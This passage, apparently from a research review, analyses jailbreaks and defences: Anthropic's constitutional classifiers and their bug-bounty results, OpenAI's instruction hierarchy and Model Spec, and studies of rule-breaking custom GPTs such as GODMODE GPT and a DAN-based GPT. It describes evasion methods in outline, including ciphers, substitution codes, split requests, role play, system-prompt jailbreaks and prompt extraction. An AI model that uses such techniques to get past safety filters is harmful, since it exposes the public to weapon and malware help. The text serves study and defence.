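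Sharma and colleagues had their output classifier check the answer as the model wrote it. After each token, the classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. With the launch-day prompt, the estimate might stay low during the apology and rise only after the leetspeak begins.

The main risk is that the output classifier stops an answer too late. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, 117 (1.17%) had already revealed harmful information when the classifier stopped them. A bug in the surrounding software can have the same effect. During Anthropic's red teaming, one such bug let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer, which made an attack appear to defeat the whole system.

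Checking every token also creates more chances for a false alarm. If each check had an independent 0.01% chance of stopping a harmless answer, a harmless 600-token answer would be cut off 5.8% of the time (1 − 0.9999⁶⁰⁰). Successive checks are not independent, since they read mostly the same text, but a single odd token can still trigger a false alarm. Anthropic later reduced this problem by averaging the scores of neighbouring tokens.

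### How well the classifiers resisted attack

For the first large test, Sharma and colleagues ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. They invited 405 people to attack a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part over two months. Each participant had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. The researchers wanted to find a universal jailbreak, one method that worked on all ten questions.

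An answer counted if it scored at least half as high on a checklist of harmful details as answers from a model without safety training. Participants knew how the system was built, and after their first submission they usually learned which answers had passed and could try once more. They submitted 113 reports over an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours of work. Nine reports answered more than six questions, but none answered all ten.

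The system in this test was too strict for ordinary use, since it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. Its resistance to attack is therefore weak evidence of how well a filter that people would accept would work.

The researchers then built a less strict version for chemical weapons. In the automated test mentioned earlier, it cut the success rate of 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. The prompts were unusually strong because the researchers had discarded any that failed on a model without safety training, so the 86% figure doesn't mean that most jailbreaks worked on Claude.

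In a comparison using prompts from the bug bounty, 14% of the attacks succeeded against Claude with safety training alone. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

The public could attack the system during a week-long demonstration in February 2025. Anthropic reported 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants then did so, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The test favoured attackers in some ways, because automatic grading showed them when an answer was good enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout.

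### False refusals and computing cost

The less strict system refused 0.38 percentage points more of Claude's ordinary traffic than Claude did without classifiers, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. But ordinary traffic contains little chemistry. When Sharma and colleagues tested 1,000 chemistry conversations, Claude itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%.

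The classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in a set written to challenge experts, compared with 1.5% in an easier set. An average error rate across all users can therefore hide a serious problem for working chemists. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the smaller ones had trouble interpreting the chemistry.

The 23.7% increase in computation is partly due to the amount of text the classifiers process. The input classifier had to process everything the user sent. In Anthropic's sample, the average input was about 19,000 tokens, while the average reply, the only place a leetspeak answer appears, was about 600.

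### Reading the request and the answer together

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, also at Anthropic, described a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. In further testing, they had found two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless material, such as computer code, and have the model reassemble it. Attackers could also have the model disguise its answer so that nobody could understand it without seeing the request.

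Leetspeak is easier for an output classifier to catch than a code defined in the user's request, because a capable classifier can read leetspeak without seeing the request. If a user tells the model to call dough "paint" and the oven "the gallery", the reply might be "Let the paint rest for an hour, then hang it in the gallery." A classifier that reads only that reply would see only odd advice about art.

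The new "exchange classifier" reads each part of the reply together with the request, so it would have the context to interpret "paint". On its own, it cost about 50% more to run than the older pair of classifiers. To save money, the researchers next had a cheap classifier read everything and pass only suspicious conversations to a more expensive one. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a small calculation on the activations that the protected model has already produced. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier.

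The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| Design | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
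| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive classifier | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computation is very large. The evidence for better protection is weaker, because attackers found so few serious jailbreaks. If the exchange classifier were no better than the older design, it would still do at least this well about 25% of the time. For the final version, the figure is about 15%. Both calculations treat the discoveries as independent. The comparison is also imperfect because the designs guarded different Claude models and the questions changed partway through.

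No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours. However, experts working outside the bounty programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find some for the version with a low-compute and a high-compute classifier.

### What the successful attacks had in common

Most attacks that got past Anthropic's classifiers kept the harmful meaning out of the text the classifier read. In the bug bounty, the best attacks often reworded a question to sound innocent. Others asked for very long answers, which could earn points on the grading checklist without being very useful. In the public demonstration, successful participants used ciphers to get past the output classifier or replaced dangerous words with harmless ones. Some also used role play, often through the system prompt.

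Disguises like these can make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues used difficult science questions to test two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. An attacker might find a disguise that reduces accuracy less, so this loss is not a dependable safeguard.

Sharma and colleagues reported that none of the successful attacks in the bug bounty used the "God-Mode" jailbreak, which they credited to Pliny. They cited a collection of Pliny's prompts from 2025, so they may not have meant the instructions in GODMODE GPT. It is also unclear how many participants tried the jailbreak. Its absence is consistent with the idea that trained classifiers easily recognise well-known templates, but it doesn't show that the classifiers in the bug bounty would have stopped Pliny's 2024 jailbreaks.

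### OpenAI's filters in 2024 and since

OpenAI has published little about the filters that checked typed conversations with GPT-4o in May 2024. The system card, released on 8 August, gives more detail about voice, including a classifier that checked whether the model was using an approved voice.

According to *Lost in Moderation* (2025), OpenAI's Moderation API served as the hate-speech filter for ChatGPT and the GPT models. Researchers tested the API in March and April 2024 and in June and July, with consistent results. In a collection of short, explicit posts, it missed 9% of the hate speech and wrongly flagged 41% of the harmless posts. In a collection with more implied hate, it missed 53% of the hate speech and wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless posts. This suggests that the API depended heavily on offensive wording. These results are weak evidence of how it would have handled instructions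 for making drugs, in leetspeak or otherwise.

The successes reported for GODMODE therefore have several possible explanations. ChatGPT may have had no output filter for that kind of content, or one that couldn't read leetspeak. A filter could also have flagged an answer without blocking it. The published screenshots and tests show only that some answers reached the user.

OpenAI has since documented a more elaborate, two-stage system for its highest-risk subjects. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 describe a fast classifier that identifies the topic, such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more computing power and examines only the conversations the first one selects. This saves computing in much the same way as Anthropic's design, but it could miss disguised text, because if the fast classifier fails to recognise the topic,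 the more capable one never examines the conversation.

OpenAI also offers outside developers a newer moderation model, omni-moderation. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) tested it and services from Amazon and Google on images, and found that simple alterations could defeat such filters. It concluded that developers should not rely on a commercial moderation service as their only safeguard.

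## The rank a model gives to a builder's instructions

Apart from any filters, training can lead a model to give an instruction more or less weight depending on who sent it. This may help explain why GODMODE GPT worked, because Pliny put the jailbreak where a builder's instructions go. In the 2023 experiment on GPT-4, moving a role-play jailbreak from the user's message to the system prompt raised its success rate from zero to 53%.

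### The same words, built in or pasted

A user can paste a jailbreak prompt into an ordinary chat, or a builder can save it as a custom GPT's instructions. In every conversation with the custom GPT, the model reads the prompt before anything the user writes. A pasted prompt affects only one chat, and may stop working if the chat gets long. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, explains that ChatGPT shortens conversations too long for the model to process, favouring the newest and most relevant text.

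The built-in paragraph also arrives through a different channel. Special markers label each piece of text as a system message, user input or output from a tool such as web search. Developers put an application's rules in system messages and train models to follow them. A model that has learned to obey reasonable system messages may also obey unreasonable ones.

GODMODE GPT's instructions remain hidden, so outsiders can't paste them into an ordinary chat and compare the results. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) made a similar comparison with harmless text. They gave 14 open models conflicting instructions, such as two ways to capitalise the field names in a data file, and recorded which one each model followed. They sent the operator's instruction (the equivalent of a builder's) either as a system message or as a user message with the same wording and label,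 "Operator policy for this deployment".

When each came first in the conversation, the system message won less often than the labelled user message on tasks that involved choosing a tool or a place to save a file. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points across all 26 configurations, which included most of the models with reasoning switched on and off. The first of two conflicting lines won between 72% and 95% of the time when they shared a message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages.

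The 2023 experiment measured something different, so these results may not contradict it. Laddha and colleagues set one harmless instruction against another, whereas a jailbreak has to overcome a trained refusal. GODMODE GPT's users also didn't want to contradict its instructions. The 2023 test is therefore closer to Pliny's jailbreak, which may well have benefited from being built into the custom GPT. But the later study shows that a system message doesn't strengthen every instruction on every model.

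### How OpenAI taught a model to rank instructions

In April 2024, a month before GPT-4o came out, OpenAI researchers published a method for training a model to rank its instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) argued that many attacks worked because models often gave system messages no more priority than text from users or third parties. It ranks system messages first, then user messages, and text from tools last.

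They were especially worried about prompt injection, in which someone slips new instructions into an application's input. For example, an email assistant might open a message containing an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model ranks text from tools below the user's request, it should ignore that instruction.

The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. If a builder sets up a baking assistant and a user asks it to reply in Spanish, the model should do so, because the request fits the builder's instructions. If the user tells it to forget baking and sell cars, the model should ignore that instruction, or refuse if it can't continue without following it. Wallace and colleagues also counted some unrelated requests as conflicts, such as asking a car sales bot to explain a physics equation.

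They produced most of the training examples automatically. To teach the model to follow compatible instructions, they used a method called context synthesis:

1. A language model wrote a request with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish.
2. It split the request into separate instructions: write a poem, use Spanish, use 20 lines.
3. The researchers placed these instructions at different levels of the ranking.
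4. They trained the model to give the reply it would have given if the whole request had been in the system message.

For conflicting instructions, the researchers used the opposite method, called context ignorance, and trained the model to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. In a translation task, for example, the text to translate might contain an order to print a certain phrase. The researchers collected good answers by adding a temporary system message that told the model to treat such orders as part of the text. They discarded any example in which the attack still worked, then trained the model on the rest without the temporary message, so that it learned to behave as though the message were there.

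For attacks through web search, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train another language model to plant instructions in search results, rewarding it when it confused the target model. They left jailbreaks out of the target model's training data to see whether the ranking would help against attacks not covered in training.

### What the training changed

Wallace and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with the ranking examples and another without them. Training on the ranking improved resistance to attacks in all the main tests. The largest gain, 63%, was against attempts to extract the system message. Gains were up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training. The two versions did about equally well on tests of general ability. Describing the ranking in a system message helped much less than training on it.

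The jailbreak tests are the most relevant to custom GPTs because the researchers put the jailbreaks in the system message, where a builder's instructions would go. They paired known jailbreaks with unsafe requests and had GPT-4 judge whether the model refused. The version trained on the ranking did more than 30% better.

This gain is puzzling, because a model that gives system messages the highest priority should more readily obey a jailbreak placed in one. The improvement probably came from something other than the ranking. Many training examples contained pushy or deceptive orders that the model learned to ignore or refuse, and it may have generalized this to similar writing wherever it appeared. Tests with harmless requests support this explanation. The trained model followed most of these requests almost as well as the other version, but it did worse when one came with text that looked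 like a jailbreak. It also refused more harmless questions about its system message.

The paper does not name a product that used the method, but OpenAI presented GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, as the first model to use it. Pliny's haiku prompt targeted GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o had come out two months earlier, so the model behind GODMODE GPT had probably not received this training.

### Hostile builders and hostile users

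Even perfect training of this kind would not have stopped GODMODE GPT. The 2024 ranking puts the builder, who writes the system message, above users in order to protect the builder from them. That makes sense for a company defending its own application, but anyone with a subscription can build a custom GPT, and the ranking doesn't protect the public from a hostile builder.

Tao, Cheng and colleagues described this danger in *Opening A Pandora's Box* at the end of 2023, shortly before the GPT Store opened. They sorted attacks by whether the custom GPT, the user or both were hostile. They identified 26 possible attacks and at least partly confirmed 19 of them in practice. The table gives one example of each case and shows what would happen under the 2024 ranking, which put builders above users, and under a ranking that put the company's rules above builders.

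| Hostile party | Example | Builder above user | Company rules above builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT only | A tax assistant secretly alters a visitor's Social Security number and sends the data elsewhere | Favours the attacker | Can protect the visitor if a rule forbids it |
| User only | A visitor tries to extract the GPT's hidden instructions | Protects the builder | Helps only if a company rule covers the request |
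| Both | A visitor asks for forbidden instructions from a GPT built to give them | No effect, because they agree | Can protect the public |

GODMODE GPT belongs in the last row, although the journalists who tried it meant no harm. Tao and colleagues called such arrangements "Malware as a Service" because a hostile builder can also upload harmful software for visitors to download. They also found public GPTs that already gave forbidden answers.

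When the builder and the visitor want the same thing, neither is cheated. The people at risk are outside the conversation and may never learn that it took place. OpenAI's system of user reports is less useful in this case, because a visitor who gets the forbidden answer they wanted has no reason to complain, unlike one who notices that their tax form came back altered.

### OpenAI's rules above the builder's

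OpenAI's *Model Spec* now deals with hostile builders by ranking the company's own rules above theirs. The October 2025 edition gives every instruction one of five levels of authority:

1. Root: fixed rules in the Spec, which nobody can override in a conversation.
2. System: other OpenAI rules, which the company can vary by product or by type of user, for example by age.
3. Developer: instructions from businesses and programmers who use OpenAI's models, and from the builders of custom GPTs.
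4. User: requests from the person in the conversation.
5. Guideline: defaults that can give way to context alone. For instance, a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to relax the default against swearing.

Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction gives them some. In the 2024 paper, Wallace and colleagues used "system" for a developer's message, which they ranked highest. The Spec uses the word more narrowly, for OpenAI's own messages, and ranks a builder's text two levels below the root rules.

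Suppose a root rule bans bread recipes, a builder writes "Always give bread recipes", and a user asks for one. The model should collect all the instructions, rank each by its source, and discard any that conflict with a higher-ranked one. Both the builder's instruction and the user's request conflict with the root rule, so the model should refuse.

OpenAI also wants models to treat builders' and users' messages as interchangeable unless both are present, in which case the builder's take priority. Moving a jailbreak from the user's message to the builder's instructions should therefore not help it override a root rule. A jailbreak's position made a large difference in 2023, which by this standard was a failure of the model, since neither version should have worked.

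OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the old one and found the order of authority "fundamentally unchanged". The Spec is still the only source of root rules. Its stated purpose for those rules now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on privacy and lawbreaking, which Mowshowitz thought was worse. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model subject to both.

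OpenAI has tried to keep the list of fixed rules short. The company's *our approach to the model spec* says that a hard safety boundary should prevail when a user asks for help with a bomb, but that a user's request to be "roasted" should normally override a default against abuse. A builder therefore has wide freedom over tone and subject, which can extend to a GPT that swears at its visitors but not to one that gives out weapon instructions.

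OpenAI acknowledges in the new edition of its Model Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) pointed out. The 2025 edition contained the same admission.

### How well models keep the order

Models vary widely in how reliably they rank a system message above a user's request. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between the two. In one, the system message banned the word "example" and the user asked for "a couple of examples". The researchers ran every test five times and scored the replies with fixed checks and, where meaning mattered, a language model. On average, the models followed the system message 84.6% of the time. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 scored 98.3%, while an open model, Qwen 3 235B, scored 60.4%.

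Models were best at keeping to permitted subjects and attitudes (93.8%) and worst at obeying limits on which tools they could use (71.0%). On a matched set of direct requests, adding clauses that strengthened the rule, including an order to ignore attempts to override it, raised the average from 78.3% to 93.2%. An honest builder could use such an order to keep a baking assistant on the subject of bread.

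A hostile builder could also take advantage of the high rank a model gives to a builder's instructions. A model scores well on the tests by McCauley and colleagues when it sides with the system message against the user. A high score therefore shows that a builder can control a GPT, but it doesn't measure whether OpenAI's rules can control the builder. In the tax example, a model that ranked the builder firmly above the user would be more likely to alter the form even if the visitor had told it not to change any numbers.

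*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found larger differences in how eight models handled conflicts over format, wording and style. Some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and for others it made no difference which message an instruction came in. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but its internal activity still showed which instruction it would follow. Adjusting that activity raised the rate at which it followed the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%. The paper tested this adjustment on one model and four conflicts, and did not test rules about safety.

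To test the Spec's order directly, researchers would need to put a jailbreak in the developer's message and ask forbidden questions. They could then repeat the test with the same text in the user's message and with no jailbreak. If the model followed the order, its refusal rate would be equally high in all three versions. Tests of harmless instructions can't replace this one, because a model might use a banned word but refuse to help with a weapon, or avoid the word but help with the weapon.

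### Whether customisation weakens the model

Ordinary builders might also weaken a model by accident. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in a random sample of 14,904 custom GPTs from the store. The researchers used an automated tool to send prepared attack prompts and checked for seven weaknesses.

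They attacked the GPTs as users would, so their results concern the second row of the table above. A GPT that fails such a test may have an honest builder. The results therefore don't show how many builders designed a GPT to misbehave, as Pliny did, or how well a built-in jailbreak works.

Role-play attacks worked on 96.51% of the GPTs, and 91.22% produced phishing material, meaning messages that trick people into giving away information. Nearly a third (31.36%) failed all seven tests. Popular GPTs were not reliably safer than obscure ones. The "Do-Everything-Now" attack, which resembles the best-known jailbreak templates, was much less successful, with success rates of up to 19.27% in the categories most vulnerable to it.

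The high rates don't all represent serious harm, because Ogundoyin and colleagues defined the attacker's goal as getting a response contrary to the GPT's normal behaviour. This covers safety failures, but also a baking assistant that agrees to play a character its builder never intended.

The researchers sent the same prompts to eight of OpenAI's own models, including GPT-4o, to test whether customisation caused the vulnerabilities. These models were generally more secure than the custom GPTs but still vulnerable to role play, reverse psychology, "Do-Everything-Now" and requests for malicious code. The researchers concluded that custom GPTs can inherit weaknesses from the underlying model and make them worse.

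There is strong evidence that custom GPTs inherit ChatGPT's weaknesses. They share its weights, so an attack that works on the model will often work on them too. It is harder to show that customisation made the weaknesses worse. Eight models are a small group to compare with thousands of GPTs, and customisation could look harmful even if it made no difference. If an attack succeeded 10% of the time on every model, customised or not, it would work on about 1,490 of the 14,904 GPTs, but with one attempt on each of the eight models, there would be a 43% chance that all eight refused (0.9⁸).

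Chance is a less likely explanation for the phishing result. More than nine in ten custom GPTs produced phishing material, yet the researchers don't list phishing among the weaknesses of OpenAI's own models. Builders' instructions could plausibly explain the difference. If they tell a GPT to write persuasive emails for any customer who asks, a request for a phishing email may seem to fall within those instructions. The study did not test the same model with and without a builder's instructions, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

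The attacks also exposed the system prompts of about 92% of the GPTs, although OpenAI's ranking method had made its largest gain against this kind of attack. Wallace and colleagues had measured that gain on GPT-3.5 Turbo in a laboratory, and it evidently did not carry over to most GPTs in the store. Hidden instructions are therefore a poor place for an honest builder to keep a secret. An outsider might also have been able to extract GODMODE GPT's instructions in the few hours it was online and test them in an ordinary chat.

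## Rule-breaking GPTs in OpenAI's store and the retirement of custom GPTs

Many of the GPTs that failed Ogundoyin and colleagues' tests may have had honest builders. In *GPTRACKER*, Shen and colleagues looked instead for builders who openly set out to break OpenAI's rules. They collected 755,297 GPTs from the store between 26 March and 23 October 2024 and judged that 2,051 of them, about 0.27%, broke the rules. Pliny published GODMODE GPT during this period.

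### How OpenAI reviewed the store

OpenAI relied on automated checks, human reviewers and user reports, each of which can miss a built-in jailbreak. An automated check that reads only the name and description would pass a GPT called "Bread Helper" even if its instructions contained a jailbreak. The review process is proprietary, so outsiders don't know whether OpenAI's software also read the hidden instructions. Human reviewers can judge context better, but the store had more than half a million GPTs by late March, and builders could edit them after publishing. Users who came for a jailbreak are unlikely to report it.

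The press reported rule-breaking GPTs within two days of the store's opening in January 2024. These reports showed that some had passed the review, but did not establish how many.

### How the researchers searched the store

The store's front page displayed only about 200 GPTs, so Shen and colleagues had to find the rest by searching. They worked in four steps:

1. Every two weeks, a program typed the 10,000 most common English words into the store's search box and saved the public details of every GPT that came up. If a known GPT was missing from the results, the program visited its link to see whether it still existed.
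2. GPT-4o mini read each GPT's name, description and conversation starters. It gave the GPT a risk score from 0 to 1 for each of 11 categories of forbidden use, which the researchers had drawn from OpenAI's policies. It did this three times, and the researchers took the average.
3. The researchers kept every GPT that scored at least 0.70 in any category, which left 3,166.
4. Two of the researchers read the same public text and kept only the GPTs that both judged to be breaking the rules.

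The human check removed about a third of the GPTs the model had flagged. In a sample of 120 false alarms, 63 GPTs showed no sign of misuse, 26 were meant to prevent it (by detecting scams, for example), and 22 were games or fiction. The other nine had too little information to judge.

The 2,051 remaining GPTs came from 1,634 builders. The table shows the number of GPTs in each category, the themes suggested by common words in the GPTs' public text, and the share of the builders' starter questions that the GPTs answered without tools. A GPT can be in more than one category. The eleventh category, sexual material involving children, had no cases.

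| Category | GPTs | Common themes | Starter questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 710 | Hacking, "spoofers" for games | 77.2% |
| Fraud | 544 | Hiding AI-written text from detectors | 58.8% |
| Economic harm | 338 | Sports betting | 77.0% |
| Pornography | 174 | Adult content and chat | 77.5% |
| Physical harm | 156 | Weapons and war | 72.9% |
| Malware | 148 | Hacking and harmful code | 83.6% |
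| Hate speech | 123 | Insults | 46.2% |
| Privacy violation | 50 | Collecting personal data | 57.8% |
| Political lobbying | 26 | Campaign material | 81.6% |
| Government decisions | 8 | Immigration and law | 93.8% |

The categories differ greatly in seriousness, but a GPT that recommends football bets counts the same as one that writes malware. The most popular rule-breaking GPT rewrote AI-generated text to evade detectors. It had about 300,000 interactions and ranked 18th in the store's writing category. Since the 2,051 GPTs averaged 361 interactions each, this one accounted for roughly 40% of the total.

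Jailbreaking was not one of the 11 categories, so the scoring could flag a jailbroken GPT only if its public text also suggested a forbidden use, such as hacking. The study therefore gives no count of GPTs with built-in jailbreaks, although it describes two examples.

Most builders (92%) made only one rule-breaking GPT. The most prolific made 97 in four hours on 11 January 2024, the day after the store opened, all meant to get past AI detectors. Many builders did little to hide. Those who made rule-breaking GPTs were slightly more likely than other builders to link a LinkedIn account to their profile (7.8% against 5.5%), which suggests that some saw their GPTs as ordinary products.

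### How many GPTs the search missed

The 0.27% figure is a minimum, as Shen and colleagues say, because they left out every GPT on which the two reviewers disagreed. These included GPTs with alarming names but harmless starter questions, and a few that invited visitors to "break" them.

The scoring also missed some rule-breaking GPTs. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.70 by testing it on 459 GPTs they had labelled by hand, and it caught 83% of the rule-breakers in that sample. But every GPT in the sample had scored at least 0.5, so the 83% figure doesn't account for rule-breakers that scored lower.

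To look for rule-breaking GPTs that the model had missed, the researchers checked 120 random GPTs that it had passed and found no violations. The true rate among the passed GPTs could still be as high as 2.5% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval), which would be more than 18,000 GPTs in a store of this size. When the researchers searched the passed GPTs for the word "jailbreak", they found four rule-breakers. One had a score of 0.50, and the other three had scores of 0.69, which is 0.01 below the threshold.

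The earlier *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) found a higher rate. According to Shen and colleagues, Su and colleagues read 1,000 GPTs by hand for that paper and found eight that broke the rules. If that rate of 0.8% held for all 755,297 GPTs, about 6,000 would break the rules. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, because at a true rate of 0.27%, a random sample of 1,000 would contain eight or more violations less than 1% of the time. The two teams may have defined violations differently, or the 1,000 GPTs may not have been typical of the store. The automated search could also have missed more than half of the violations. The check of 120 GPTs that the search had passed can't rule this out, because it would have found no violations about half the time even if the true rate in the store were 0.8%.

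A bigger gap in the review was that builders could hide their intentions. A builder could put a jailbreak in the instructions of a GPT called "Bread Helper" and mention only recipes in its public description, and neither the model nor the reviewers would detect it.

The researchers found some hidden misuse by checking the websites that builders had linked to. They ran 26,275 web domains through VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of many security companies, and counted a domain as malicious if at least four companies flagged it. Fifty domains met this test and appeared on 446 GPTs. One builder had made 21 GPTs about cryptocurrency, AI and similar subjects that sent visitors to an apparently harmless site, which then redirected them to one suspected of stealing personal information. Another had made 80 GPTs with ordinary titles, such as a coding assistant and a logo designer,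 that linked to a suspected malware site. People had used these 80 GPTs more than 139,000 times. Checking links is a good way to find scams, but it can't detect a jailbroken GPT that doesn't link to a website.

Finding hidden jailbreaks requires testing the GPTs with prompts. The researchers estimated that sending a single prompt to every GPT would take four to six years under ChatGPT's message limits. OpenAI sets those limits and could do it much faster. Shen and colleagues recommended that store owners ask suspicious GPTs a standard set of forbidden questions and compare the replies with those of the unmodified model. If a GPT repeatedly answers a question that plain ChatGPT refuses, the builder's additions are probably responsible, even if the GPT's description doesn't mention them.

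### What happened when the researchers reported them

On 11 September 2024, Shen and colleagues sent OpenAI a list of 1,804 rule-breaking GPTs. By the next collection on 25 September, 1,316 of them (73%) were gone, and more disappeared in the following weeks. The researchers reported another 247 on 12 November and were still waiting for a reply when they submitted the paper.

The researchers counted a GPT as removed if it was available in one collection and unavailable in the next. They don't explain how they distinguished GPTs that OpenAI took down from those that builders deleted or made private. But OpenAI was almost certainly responsible for most of the September removals. Removals had been steady for months, and more than a thousand builders are very unlikely to have deleted the reported GPTs on their own in the same two weeks.

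OpenAI could therefore remove rule-breaking GPTs quickly once it had a list. Many of them had been in the store for months, so the delay seems to have come mainly from finding them. After two weeks, 488 were still online, perhaps because OpenAI was still working through the list or because it disagreed with some of the researchers' judgements. A GPT about sports betting is a more debatable case than one that writes malware.

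These results don't show what share of rule-breaking GPTs OpenAI caught by itself. GPTs that its review blocked before publication never appeared in the data, and most of those it removed quickly didn't either, since a GPT that stayed online for one day had about a 7% chance (1 in 14) of being there when the program ran. Pliny's GODMODE GPT, for example, appeared and disappeared between the runs on 22 May and 5 June, so the study would have missed it even if Pliny had listed it in the store.

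### A GPT with an old role-play jailbreak

One of the GPTs in the illegal activity category offered visitors a starter question about crossing borders without permission. When Shen and colleagues asked this GPT and ordinary GPT-4o the question, only the custom GPT answered.

The researchers then got the GPT to reveal its hidden instructions, which contained a version of DAN ("do anything now"), one of the oldest and best-known ChatGPT jailbreaks. DAN prompts try to have the model play a character without restrictions. The GPT used no files, tools or outside services to answer the question.

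This is the closest published parallel to GODMODE GPT, and the question was in normal spelling. It suggests that a built-in jailbreak could work in OpenAI's store without leetspeak, as the 2023 experiment with a hostile system prompt had suggested for GPT-4. But the researchers describe only one question, and a chatbot's replies vary. They would have needed to ask many questions, several times each, to show how much the instructions changed the replies.

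It is also surprising that such a familiar jailbreak got into the store. A search of builders' instructions for well-known templates should have found it, so either OpenAI didn't run that search or the search failed.

### What the answer rates measure

The researchers also ran a larger test. A browser extension opened each of the 1,314 rule-breaking GPTs that had conversation starters, clicked the starters and recorded the replies, producing 4,579 conversations. GPT-4 Turbo then judged whether each reply answered the question and rated its harmfulness from 1 to 5.

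In the table above, GPTs without tools answered more than 70% of the questions in most categories. But the builders had written these questions, and they presumably chose ones that showed what their GPTs could do. Some may also have been harmless enough for plain ChatGPT to answer. The category with the highest rate, government decisions, also had the lowest average harm score among GPTs without tools (2.94). Apart from the role-play jailbreak example, Shen and colleagues don't report asking plain GPT-4o the same questions, so the rates don't show how much the builders' instructions weakened the model's refusals.

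Suppose a baking GPT answers eight of its ten starter questions. Its instructions made no measurable difference if plain ChatGPT also answers eight, but they probably made a large difference if ChatGPT answers only one.

The researchers also concluded that GPTs connected to outside services were more likely to answer. In the illegal activity category, GPTs that called an outside service answered every question, compared with 77% for those using no tools. But only 49 conversations across all categories involved an outside service, and the researchers reported rates for groups as small as five. If the illegal activity group had only five conversations and the true rate was 77%, all five would get answers 27% of the time. In the economic harm category, GPTs that used outside services answered less often (64% against 77%), partly because connections failed.

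The evidence about ChatGPT's built-in tools, such as web search, is better. GPTs that used them had higher answer rates in eight of the nine categories with enough data. But those GPTs also had different instructions and were asked different questions, so the tools may not have caused the difference. A builder clearly didn't need the tools, since about 80% of the tested GPTs answered at least one question using text alone.

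### Vortex GPT

On 31 May 2024, two days after Pliny announced GODMODE GPT, another builder created "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]". It was still available when Shen and colleagues collected data on 17 July but was gone by 31 July, so it lasted between 47 and 61 days. On 3 August the same builder created "Vortex GPT", which the researchers also judged rule-breaking.

A GPT with "JAILBROKEN" in its title had therefore stayed online for about two months. An automated search of titles would have found it immediately. The builder replaced it within 17 days, and perhaps in as few as three. The builder may have changed the title to avoid such a search, but the reasons are unknown.

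OpenAI removed GODMODE GPT within hours, according to Tom's Hardware. Publicity is the obvious explanation for the difference from Vortex GPT, and it may also have hastened the removal of the Epstein GPT, but two jailbroken GPTs are too few to establish this. The two may also have differed in how well the jailbreaks worked, how many people used them, whether anyone reported them, and whether they were listed in the store. Shen and colleagues don't describe Vortex GPT's instructions or replies, so it may not have been an effective jailbreak despite its title. Its builder, rather than OpenAI, may have taken it down in July.

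GODMODE GPT is known because journalists covered it, and Vortex GPT because it lasted long enough for a study that searched every two weeks to find it. A jailbroken GPT that OpenAI quietly removed on its first day would probably appear in neither the news nor the study, so such removals could have been common or rare.

The researchers found only five builders who created a new rule-breaking GPT after an earlier one was removed. That number is probably too low, because they matched GPTs by account, and a builder could have returned under a new account. They would also have missed a remade GPT with a harmless description.

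### The retirement of GPT-4o

By 2026 OpenAI had begun to withdraw both the model behind GODMODE GPT and the feature Pliny had used to share it, starting with the model, GPT-4o. OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT once, when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Paying customers complained, and OpenAI restored it within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to other models.

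OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users on 13 February 2026. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, published by OpenAI, says business and education customers could still use it in custom GPTs until 3 April. According to Techzine, OpenAI said it retired the model because newer ones had improved enough to replace it and only 0.1% of users still chose it.

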